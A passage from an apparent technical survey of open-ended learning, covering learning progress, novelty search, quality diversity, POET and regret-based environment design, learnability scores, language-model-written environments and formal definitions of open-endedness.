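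An agent with hand-made groups of goals learned even faster, because the researchers had put all the impossible goals in one group that it could quickly dismiss. The test also did not show whether learning progress can filter out trivial goals. The agent always failed at the impossible goals, so they produced no progress, and the world had no learnable but dull goals like those in OMNI.

### Could better estimates of transfer replace the filter?

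One reply to OMNI is that the agent needs no sense of human interest, only a better measure of what practice achieves. Collecting seven pieces of wood is dull after collecting six because it helps with so little else. An agent could therefore score each task i by the effect of practising it on every task j:

V(i) = Σ (competence at j after practising i − competence at j before).

In the four-activity example, the table still scores 0.20, because knowing its contents doesn't improve any other predictions. The law scores 0.05 on its own, but if knowing it also improves 20 other predictions by 0.02 each, its total is 0.45.

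OMNI's results give this reply some support. The agent's average success rate over all 105 learnable tasks, including the dull ones, rose from 0.42 to 0.56 with the filter. Practising the interesting tasks therefore worked better even on a measure that gave them no extra weight. An agent with accurate estimates of transfer might have found the same policy without GPT-3.

Getting such estimates is harder. Measuring them directly would mean practising each task and then retesting the agent on all the others. With 105 tasks, that makes 10,920 pairs, and the results change as the agent learns. MAGELLAN doesn't solve this problem, because it detects changes in competence at a goal without identifying which practice caused them. It therefore can't credit a useful exercise for its effects on other goals.

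*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) combines measured learning progress with a language model's estimates of how much each task would help with later ones and whether practising it now is likely to work. The second estimate matters for tasks at which the agent has never succeeded. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles objects skilfully but has not yet peeled an egg. Its measured progress on that task is zero, although it may need only a few more attempts. Across the full set of 256 goals in Craftax, a game related to Crafter, the benefits ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted to the end of training, depending on how the learner transferred skills between tasks. The language model still draws on human writing, but the method asks it whether one skill helps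 with another, which experiments can check, rather than whether people would find the skill interesting.

Even a perfect estimate of transfer would depend on which tasks are in the sum. In OMNI's Crafter world, 90 of the 105 learnable tasks were dull, so a skill that helped only with those could outscore one that helped with all 15 interesting tasks. If the list contained a hundred tables with overlapping entries, memorising one would transfer to many of the others and could easily score higher than learning the law. An agent that adds tasks to its own list could create this situation itself. Amayuelas and colleagues call an agent curious if it chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and open-ended only if it also decides for itself what is worth understanding. Learning progress, with or without transfer, makes an agent curious in this sense. To be open-ended, the agent would also need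 its own way of deciding which tasks belong in the sum and how much each should count.

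## Novelty search, quality diversity and the choice of behaviour descriptors

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley proposed as an alternative to pursuing objectives, rewards a candidate solution for behaving differently from earlier ones. Unlike learning progress, which has to be measured on a list of tasks, it needs no tasks and doesn't measure learning. It compares behaviours using a behaviour descriptor, a list of measured features such as where a robot stopped or how much energy it used. People have usually written that list by hand.

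### Distance from earlier behaviour

Novelty search breeds new candidates from the best of a population, like any evolutionary algorithm, but it replaces the usual score for closeness to an objective. The computer runs each candidate, records its descriptor, and finds the k nearest descriptors in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The score is the average distance to those neighbours,

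ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of candidate x. Candidates with the highest scores reproduce. Those whose score exceeds a threshold also enter the archive, so the search gains little by returning to behaviour it has already tried.

Lehman and Stanley illustrate the idea with a simulated two-legged robot. Selecting for distance travelled favours robots that fall as far forwards as possible, which may not lead to walking. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, but these soon run out, and then a robot has to stay on its feet to do anything different. Over 50 runs of each method, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance.

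Novelty search includes no test for success. If a person wants a walking robot, someone has to check each candidate against that goal and stop the search when one passes.

### The deceptive maze

The best-known test of novelty search uses a simulated robot that has a fixed time to get through a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to nearby walls, and four more indicate the direction of the goal. A small neural network steers the robot, and evolution gradually adds connections to it. Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring the robots. The objective-based search rewarded them for finishing close to the goal. Novelty search used the finishing position as its descriptor and did not use the goal's location in scoring.

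In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends bring the robot close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal, both in the main experiment and in some variations on it.

| How the search chose parents | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Novelty of finishing position | 39 of 40 |
| The same, with the archive limited to 250 entries | 40 of 40 |
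| Novelty of distance from the goal | 11 of 40 |
| At random | 4 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty of finishing position, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 |

In one passage, Lehman and Stanley report that objective-based search, which selects for closeness to the goal, succeeded in 4 of 40 runs. It worked no better than choosing parents at random. In the easier maze, novelty search and objective-based search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and objective-based search about 56,000. Later tests used harder mazes. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and objective-based search in none. A variant that rewards departures from predicted behaviour succeeded in 67.

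However, the choice of finishing position as the descriptor draws on knowledge of the task. The goal is a place, and Lehman and Stanley explain that they ignored the robot's route because what matters in a maze is where it ends up. A robot can also be unusual in its speed, its route or the way it wobbles, and the descriptor ignored all of these. The search still had to find the right place, but a person had already decided that it should search among finishing positions.

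### What happens when the descriptor changes

Lehman and Stanley tested a more detailed descriptor because they expected readers to worry that it would leave the search endlessly exploring pointless variations. They recorded the robot's position at up to 200 moments during each trial, which produced a descriptor of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently, without a significant loss of speed. They suggest this is because the neural networks start small and grow. Wandering with no pattern generally needs a complicated network, so the search finds simpler and more regular behaviour first.

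Making the descriptor much cruder also did little harm. A grid divided the maze into squares, and all positions in the same square counted as identical. The search was slowest with a four-by-four grid, which still distinguished distant parts of the maze. It then took about 117,000 trials on average, roughly three times the usual number.

Distance from the goal was a far worse descriptor because it merges unrelated places. A robot in a dead end and a robot on the correct route count as the same if they stop equally far from the goal. If the search finds the dead end first, the robot on the correct route gets a low novelty score, and the search may never build on it.

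Removing two outer walls caused a different failure. The descriptor stayed the same, but robots could now reach endless new positions in the empty space outside the maze. These positions counted as novel even though reaching them required no skill at getting around walls, so the search became almost useless for solving the maze.

Lehman and Stanley did not test a completely irrelevant descriptor, but the effect is easy to estimate for an extreme case, a random number attached to each trial. Novelty would then amount to a random score, and random selection solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs.

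Together, these experiments suggest that a descriptor's level of detail matters less than whether it separates the intermediate steps, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, that lead to the goal. This is easy to check in a maze with a known exit, but in open-ended research nobody knows in advance which steps will prove useful, so we can't be sure that a descriptor separates them.

Novelty search can produce trivial results even with a good descriptor. After solving the maze, it can continue indefinitely, evolving robots that stop at slightly different points. Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find these robots underwhelming.

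### Endpoint or energy

An invented example shows that the descriptor can completely determine what counts as new. An archive holds two robots, and a search must choose between two candidates, X and Y. Endpoints are in metres and energies in joules. The last two columns give the distance to the nearest robot in the archive.

| | Endpoint | Energy | Novelty by endpoint | Novelty by energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
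| Archive, first robot | 2 | 10 | | |
| Archive, second robot | 3 | 50 | | |
| Candidate X | 9 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Candidate Y | 2.5 | 95 | 0.5 | 45 |

The search selects X when the descriptor is the endpoint, because X travelled much farther than either earlier robot. When the descriptor is energy, it selects Y, which stopped between the two earlier robots but used nearly twice as much energy as the second and more than nine times as much as the first. The choices are the same if novelty is measured as the average distance to both archived robots instead of the distance to the nearest.

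Even when both features are included, someone has to decide how many joules count as much as a metre. If the energy is in joules, X scores √(7² + 1²), or about 7.1, and Y scores about 45. If it is in kilojoules, X scores 6.0 and Y scores 0.5. Changing the units reverses the choice, even though the robots did the same things.

The choice of descriptor also determines whether noise counts as new. Suppose the descriptor lists every dot on a screen of random black and white dots. Each screen then differs from every earlier one in about half its dots, so the search always finds new screens novel. If the descriptor is instead the share of white dots, every large screen scores close to 0.5 and the search soon moves on to other behaviours. Agents with a world model have to estimate what is random, but here a person can remove the noise by choosing what to measure. That choice could also hide a discovery,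 such as a faint but regular pattern among the dots that doesn't change the share of white ones.

A behaviour descriptor in effect specifies what the search is for, even though nobody writes it as a goal. This role is harder to notice than a reward's because a list of measurements looks like a neutral description.

### The best solution of each kind

Novelty search keeps solutions that are different, whether they are good or poor. Quality diversity adds a measure of quality and looks for the best solution of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the standard quality diversity algorithm, as a way to map how performance varies with features that interest the user. A drug company, for example, might want the most effective molecule at each combination of size and production cost.

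The user chooses the features and the quality score. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid, and places some random solutions in the cells that match their features. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its solution with small random changes.
2. Run the new solution and measure its features and its quality.
3. Find the cell that matches those features.
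4. Keep the new solution if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant, and otherwise discard it.

In the robot example, suppose the grid divides endpoints into one-metre steps and the quality score rewards low energy use. X lands in an empty cell and stays. The algorithm discards Y because it lands in the same cell as the first archived robot, which used less energy, only 10 joules. Suppose instead that the grid divides energy into steps of 20 joules and the quality score rewards distance. Y then takes an empty cell, and X replaces the first archived robot. The final collection depends on which feature the user assigned to the grid and which to the score.

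Solutions compete only within their own cell, so an unusual one can survive without beating the best one overall. This can help even when the user wants only the single best solution. Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on a simulated eight-pixel retina, using a grid whose dimensions were connection cost and modularity, the degree to which a network divides into separate parts. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites found better networks than an evolutionary search that pursued performance alone. Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of four successful networks and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. They described their data as preliminary.

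### A robot that loses a leg

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. Their descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, the grid had 15,625 cells. The quality score was how far the robot walked forwards in five seconds. Before any damage, MAP-Elites tried 40 million ways of walking in simulation, which took about two weeks on one computer and filled about 13,000 cells.

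This map replaces a diagnosis of the fault. When the robot slows down, it chooses the gait x with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x),

where μ is the predicted speed, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction and κ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. The robot tries the gait for a few seconds and then corrects its predictions for that gait and for others with similar leg contacts. If a gait that relies on the broken leg fails, the predictions for related gaits therefore fall too. The robot stops once it has found a gait at least 90% as fast as the best it still expects.

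The researchers tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, or two legs missing. A standard hand-designed gait, which moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, moved the damaged robot at only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. The gaits the robot found reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second. Recovery typically took about a minute and eight trials.

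Most of the benefit came from the map. In simulated tests with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 trials, and picking gaits from the map at random reached 0.21. Without the map, a standard search through the 36 numbers that control the robot's legs reached 0.04.

Cully and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a descriptor need not be well chosen. They built new maps with ten other descriptors, including body tilt, energy used by each leg and the force of each foot on the ground. Median speeds after 17 trials ranged from 0.204 to 0.241 metres per second, and the original descriptor gave 0.241. When they picked six features at random from a pool of 63, the robot reached 0.232. They concluded that the choice of descriptor was not critical.

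However, the random features came from a list that people had drawn up, and all of them described how the robot walked. The quality score also favoured fast forward movement in every cell, whatever the grid measured. Novelty search selects on the descriptor alone, so a careless choice of descriptor is likely to do more damage there, as the failures in the maze suggest.

Cully and colleagues' second robot, an arm with eight joints, shows that a descriptor can matter even with a quality score. The arm had to drop a ball into a bin after various kinds of damage, and its map described each movement only by the final position of the hand. It succeeded in every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. The map lacked the movements that would have worked. The researchers attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which left out important differences between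 the arm's movements.

### Learning the descriptor from sensor data

One remedy for any human assumptions in hand-made descriptors is to let the machine learn its own. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) does this with an algorithm called AURORA. Each robot records raw sensor data, such as a camera picture, and an encoder compresses the data into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. The algorithm alternates between searching for new behaviour with the current encoder and retraining the encoder on everything the search has kept.

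*Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) points out that when AURORA retrains, the features of solutions already in the archive can shift, so it also has to adjust how far apart solutions must be. Two robots that looked distinct before retraining may look nearly identical afterwards. AURORA retrains less often as the search goes on, because the archive changes more slowly. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) nevertheless reports that AURORA has significant difficulty learning from data that the search is still producing.

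Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on a maze, a six-legged robot and an arm that pushes an air-hockey puck. It performed about as well as searches with hand-made descriptors, and its collections were diverse in more ways. In air hockey, for example, the hand-made descriptor was the puck's final position, so two different paths to the same spot counted as one behaviour. AURORA received 50 successive puck positions, so it could distinguish them.

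People still chose the sensors, and in all three tasks the sensor data contained everything needed to work out the hand-made descriptor. In the maze, a picture taken from above showed almost nothing except where the robot had stopped, so the encoder could learn little besides position. A camera also couldn't distinguish the first archived robot in the earlier example from one that stopped in the same pose after using nine times the energy. Learning from pictures can therefore replace only the choice among features that the camera records.

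People also designed the quality scores, which penalised energy use in two of the tasks and, for the six-legged robot, rewarded movement along a circular path. Grillotti and Cully measured AURORA's diversity by dividing the range of the hand-made descriptor into a 40 by 40 grid and counting the cells its solutions reached. This allows a fair comparison with the older methods, but human descriptors still helped to define success.

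Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, try to avoid choosing features by starting from a complete description of behaviour. For a policy π, the rule by which an agent selects actions, they use

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. This records how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. If the agent can observe the full state of its environment, the record identifies the policy completely under standard assumptions, so nothing is lost at this stage.

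The record is too large to use as a descriptor, so AutoQD converts it into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists approximates the difference between the two records, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the approximation improves with more trials and longer lists. AutoQD then finds the few directions in which the policies found so far differ most. High-scoring policies count for more, so the task's reward influences which differences the search explores. This is sensible for engineering, but it brings the human goal back through the descriptor in a drive meant to have none.

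The conversion also needs a setting for how close two states must be to count as similar. The same setting applies to all the state variables, so switching from joules to kilojoules could again change which policies look new unless someone rescales the data. People also choose which variables make up the state. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with hand-made descriptors and two versions of AURORA on six simulated control tasks. They report that AutoQD found diverse, high-performing policies without a predefined descriptor.

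Some recent work changes the search instead of the encoder. A fixed grid works poorly with learned descriptors because their range isn't known in advance and keeps changing. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) reports a method that adapts to the part of the descriptor space the search can currently reach. The method worked with both hand-made descriptors and ones learned as in AURORA, which makes learned descriptors more practical. The paper doesn't test whether learned descriptors pick out more important differences.

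### Ratings, labels and language models

Other methods build the descriptor from human judgement. In one approach, people pick the two most similar of three solutions, and a model learns from their choices to place similar solutions close together. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis cite 2024 work by Ding and colleagues as an example of descriptors based on human data. Nobody has to name the relevant features in advance, but the descriptor depends on what the raters notice. People watching videos of the robots in the earlier example would easily see that X travelled farther but might not notice that Y used more energy.

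A classifier can also supply the descriptor. Grillotti and Cully describe Innovation Engines, a system that searches for new kinds of images. Its descriptor was the set of labels predicted by a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image counted as new if it resembled a human-defined category that earlier images had not. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which concerns searches for new sounds, notes that descriptors from such classifiers can inherit biases from the classifiers' training data.

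A language model can also judge novelty without producing a descriptor, which removes the need to choose units or a distance formula. OMNI-EPIC, the task-inventing system from the previous section, does this when it discards a task that isn't interestingly different from its closest matches in the archive. Human influence then comes from the model's training text and the instruction that defines "interesting", both of which are harder to inspect than a list of two features.

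### Image models and artificial life

Researchers in artificial life build simulated worlds with simple rules and look for lifelike patterns in them. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASAL, a method that automates this search. ASAL turns each simulation into pictures and passes them to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the internet. CLIP converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar embeddings.

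One version of ASAL looks for a collection of simulations that are as different from each other as possible. Another looks for a single simulation that keeps producing new sights. At each time T, it finds the most similar earlier picture, and it favours simulations in which that similarity stays low:

score = average over T of [highest similarity between the picture at T and any earlier picture].

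The lowest score wins. This is close to novelty search with one neighbour, except that the comparison is with the simulation's own past.

Kumar and colleagues applied this score to all 262,144 rule sets in a family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many neighbours are alive. The Game of Life, long famous for its variety, ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging because CLIP was given no list of interesting rules. But 5% of the family is about 13,000 rule sets, so the ranking narrows the search but does not single out the rule set that people have found most rewarding.

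The ASAL paper also compared embeddings with raw pixels. In searches for varied flocks and cell-like creatures, CLIP and another image model, DINOv2, produced collections that looked more diverse to people than the pixel version did. People judged this by eye, without a score. In the Game of Life family, the simulation that ASAL chose with CLIP kept moving to new regions of CLIP's embedding space, while one chosen with pixels settled down. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the search was optimised using the same CLIP embeddings.

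Kumar and colleagues write that their method "outsources the subjectivity" of measuring open-endedness to the model that represents the pictures, which stands in for a human observer. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which builds on ASAL, likewise gives such models' representation of human notions of interestingness as one reason for using them. CLIP's training included captions, in which people describe what they consider worth mentioning. DINOv2 learned from images without captions.

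People made several other choices before CLIP processed any images. They selected the families of simulations and, for one of them, started from a creature that an earlier researcher had found. They left another family out of the search for endless novelty because they suspected it was flexible enough to produce change without meaningful structure. Each simulation also needs a renderer, a program that turns its internal state into a picture. ASAL can't distinguish between simulations that obey different laws but produce the same pictures.

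## POET and other methods that invent their own environments

Quality diversity collects many solutions to one fixed problem. The six-legged robot had thousands of gaits, but its task was always to walk forwards quickly. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that changes the problems too. POET generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged robots while it trains the robots to cross them.

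### One round of POET

POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of one environment and one agent that trains there. In the walker experiments, the environment is a two-dimensional obstacle course and the agent is a small neural network that moves the robot's hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forwards and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points. The first pair is flat ground and an untrained network. From there, POET repeats four steps, some of them only at intervals:

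1. Copy courses on which the paired agent already scores at least 200, and randomly change the numbers that describe their obstacles, such as the height of stumps or the width of gaps.
2. Try a copy of the parent's agent on each new course. Discard the course if the score is below 50, because it is too hard, or above 300, because it is too easy. This test is called the minimal criterion. Among the courses that pass, prefer those least like earlier ones, using the same kind of distance as novelty search.
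3. Train every agent on its own course.
4. Try agents on each other's courses, both as they are and after a little practice. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, replace the resident with a copy of the visitor.

When the list is full, the oldest pairs make way for new ones.

The last step, transfer, can help in ways that are hard to plan. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump over them. POET then moved this agent back to the flat ground, where its upright gait reached 349 points, compared with 309 for the crouching gait after the same amount of training.

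### Courses that direct training failed to solve

The researchers took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents on them from scratch with the same learning algorithm. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, all far below the 230 required to solve a course. These agents walked up to an obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

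Another method started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles towards those of the target course. With the same amount of computation as POET, it often solved the easier courses but fell well short on the harder ones. Transfer seems to explain much of the difference. POET solved courses in the hardest category in all three of its runs, but none in three further runs without transfer.

The comparison favors POET because every target was a course POET had already solved. It leaves out any course that direct training would solve but POET would never reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach any particular target. This matters less when the aim is to find new problems than when someone needs a specific problem solved.

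### What Enhanced POET changed

The original POET measured novelty by comparing obstacle settings, so applying it to another kind of problem would have required a new list of features. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compares courses by how the agents rank on them. It runs all current and archived agents on a course, clips extremely high and low scores, and converts the ranks to numbers from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst.

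Suppose three agents are compared, and the third walks with one leg raised. On flat ground they finish in the order first, second, third, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). On high stumps the raised leg helps and the order reverses, giving (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A hilly course that leaves the original order unchanged has a distance of zero from flat ground, however different it looks. The measure therefore doesn't need a description of terrain features such as stumps. With the old terrain generator, it produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-made measure did, but took 82% more computation.

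Enhanced POET's new terrain generator is a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. It starts with flat or sloping ground, and mutations gradually add connections that allow more complex terrain. Direct training solved none of the courses sampled from the last tenth of Enhanced POET's runs.

To measure whether a run keeps inventing, the researchers count the new environments it creates and eventually solves. Each environment must pass the minimal criterion against every agent the run has produced so far, so a course that an old agent finds easy doesn't count. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. The count treats all solved courses as equal, so it shows whether a run is still producing new challenges but not whether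 they are worth solving.

### The terrain generator sets the limit

Every course that POET creates has the form

E = G(z),

where z is a set of numbers and G is the program that turns them into terrain. (In Enhanced POET, z describes the small neural network.) Mutation changes z, and the minimal criterion and the novelty measure select among the results. Nothing in the loop changes G, so POET can never create a course that G can't produce.

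The original G could produce only stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground, each up to a fixed maximum, and the levelling-off at 20,000 rounds is what one would expect once those options run out. The new G can in theory draw a landscape in any amount of detail. But it returns a single height for each horizontal position, so it can't make a tunnel or an overhang, and it can't add a seesaw or a second robot. Wang and colleagues expect that the count would eventually level off with the new G too, and they attribute the limit to the domain, which people supply, rather than to the algorithm.

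People also supplied the scoring rule, which rewards the robot for moving from left to right on every course. POET generates new obstacles but doesn't change that rule.

### Designing environments by regret

The minimal criterion needs thresholds such as 50 and 300, which somebody has to choose for each domain. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced them with regret:

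regret = (best possible score on a level) − (the agent's score on it).

Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score, so it is zero for both impossible levels and mastered ones. The best possible score isn't known in advance, so PAIRED substitutes the score of a second learning agent. A third network builds the levels, and its reward is the difference between the two agents' scores. This reward is highest for levels that the second agent solves and the first doesn't. If quick solutions score higher, the reward favors the easiest such level, which suits a learner. One weakness is that the third network also gets no reward for a solvable level that neither agent can solve yet.

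Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes the agents had never seen. PAIRED's agents solved 40% of trials in one difficult maze and 18% in another. Agents trained against a level builder that only tried to make them fail solved 10% of trials in the first maze and none in the second. Agents trained on random levels solved none in either maze.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combined regret with POET's mutations. Their method, ACCEL, makes small edits to levels with high estimated regret and trains a single agent on the results. On the walker, it reached courses about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% of the simulated steps. The agent solved 12% of new courses from the hardest category, compared with 2% for the best other method tested. That comparison did not include POET, which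 trains each agent to specialize in one exact course, whereas ACCEL's agent must handle a new layout each time.

### What the regret scores measured

ACCEL and related methods estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. One common score is the best result the agent has ever had on a level minus the result it now expects. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two such scores on 2,500 levels for a simulated robot that navigates with a laser sensor. It concluded that the scores track the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so the agent spends much of its training on levels it has already mastered.

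Their detailed measurements are less clear-cut than that conclusion. The score just described rose slightly with success rate. The other was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but it was so noisy that it often picked solved levels too. Regret itself was still useful. When the researchers used only solvable levels, where regret is close to the failure rate, training on high-regret levels worked as well as their own method. They suspect that the agent predicts its own results badly because it sees only part of its surroundings. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that such errors matter because the choice of levels determines what the agent learns, and the agent's results then determine the next choice.

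Some later work tries to estimate regret more accurately. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report a new regret score that identifies difficult levels better. The gains were largest in big environments when they combined the score with a generator that builds each level piece by piece. *TRACED* (2025) adds an estimate of how much practice on one level reduces regret on others, which brought further gains. This estimate is a version of the transfer sum discussed under learning progress that takes less computation.

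### Why p(1 − p) peaks at one half

Rutherford and colleagues dropped regret and scored each level by its learnability,

L = p(1 − p),

where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is how much its success rate could still rise. Completing the square gives

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

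The squared term is never negative, so L reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p = 1/2. L is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. L is also the variance of a yes-or-no result, so it is highest where the agent's results are least consistent.

Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest L, and trains the agent on a mix of these and random levels. In three simulated domains, its agents did better on their own worst levels than agents trained with established methods did on theirs. In a fourth, where several robots shared a map, its agents did better on both hand-designed and random test maps. With a single robot, average success over all levels was about the same for every method.

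The four activities from the start of the report show what the score leaves out. Here p is the share of correct predictions.

| Activity | L, first period | L, second period |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Mastered task | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Arbitrary table | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| Physical law | 0.248 | 0.240 |

White noise scores highest both times, because guesses about a coin flip are right half the time no matter how long the agent trains. Rutherford and colleagues therefore restrict the score to tasks without randomness. Without the noise, the law ranks first, but only because its success rate is closer to one half. If the two success rates were swapped, the table would rank first. The formula depends only on p, so it can't reflect whether a task matters. An agent that invents its own tasks could also keep L at its maximum by writing tables just long enough that it gets half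 the entries right.

### Environments written as code

A language model that writes programs can replace the terrain generator and greatly widen the range of environments a system can invent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses such a model to write new levels for the survival game Craftax. The code can change the map, the agent's starting equipment and the rules of combat. The system uses p(1 − p) to decide which earlier levels to build on and which to replay. Agents trained this way scored 17% higher on average in the full game than agents trained with the strongest rival method, and they sometimes won late fights that agents from earlier methods never won.

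At first the agents ignored the goals the language model set and collected the easy rewards that Craftax gives for things like eating, so the system couldn't tell a level that was too hard from one the agent wasn't trying to solve. The researchers added a bonus for completing the set goal, worth at least twice what the agent expected to earn in the ordinary game. Every level and its goal are still only a means of making the agent better at a game that people chose, and the game's engine limits what the code can do.

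In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the programs that try to solve them. The environment writer keeps whichever level the current mixture of programs handles worst. Impossible levels would meet this criterion best, so the researchers had to write checks by hand to confirm that mazes could be solved. The levels grew more complex in all three test domains: mazes, navigation around obstacles and city driving. Keeping a mixture of old and new programs was essential, because the newest program alone could no longer solve earlier levels.

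Developers also use adaptive environments to train language models. *RLVE* (2025) adjusts the difficulty of 400 kinds of problem to a small model's current ability. This raised the model's average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training added only 0.49 points despite using more than three times the computing power. Adding more kinds of problem consistently helped, but people engineered all 400 by hand. *SCALER* (2026) automates more of this work, though it still starts from programming problems that people chose to write. It converts these into adjustable environments and replaces the ones the model can no longer learn from.

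### Open-ended for whom?

Researchers call systems like POET open-ended, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the term a precise meaning. An observer watches a system produce a series of items, such as obstacle courses or scientific papers. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

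- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The items must keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, and easier for one who keeps learning. A noisy TV fails the first condition because its static stops being novel once the observer knows the probabilities. A TV that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. POET meets both conditions for a human observer, but only until its agents can solve every terrain its generator can make.

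The same system can be open-ended for one observer but not for another. Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as an example, a program that taught itself to play Go better than any human. Its successive versions kept surprising expert players, who could also learn from them. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never be surprised, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn anything from the moves.

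The definition does not specify the observer, but Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observer for both usefulness and safety. They also allow a system to observe itself, or to contain a stand-in for the human observer, such as a language model that filters tasks by how interesting humans would find them. What counts as interesting depends on how the observer measures error, and someone has to choose that measure without knowing what the system will produce.

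Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on this choice of error measure. Suppose a machine publishes a new card game every week, each with one more arbitrary rule than the last. If the error is the number of rules the observer fails to predict, then ℓ(t, T) = T − t. This grows with T and shrinks with t, so the machine is open-ended, even though learning its rules doesn't help the observer predict anything else. An observer who measured error only on predictions about the rest of the world would learn nothing from the games.

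*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) calls an environment open-ended if increasingly valuable performance requires the agent to keep acquiring information at a rate that doesn't fade to zero. This would exclude the card games unless knowing their rules improved performance. Open-endedness then depends on how valuable performance is defined rather than on the observer's error measure. Hughes and colleagues see the practical danger in broad fields such as mathematics, where an open-ended system may get lost in obscure theorems, and they want people to be able to steer it towards useful ones.

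## Self-proposed problems in theorem proving and reasoning

An agent that invents its own problems needs a way to check its answers. This is easy in mathematics and programming, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof and a computer can run code to see what it produces. These checks don't help the agent choose its problems. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) contrasts mathematics with Go, where the rules fix both the starting position and how the winner is decided. The rules of mathematics determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statement to try to prove.

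### The simplest task still out of reach

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed an algorithm that searches for a new task and a better solver at the same time. It tries out pairs, each made up of a task and a modified solver, and accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

- The current solver can't solve the new task.
- The modified solver can.
- The modified solver can still solve every earlier task.

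The algorithm then starts again from the modified solver. It favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so it tends to pick the simplest task the solver cannot yet do. Doing an old task faster, or with less storage, also counts as a new task.

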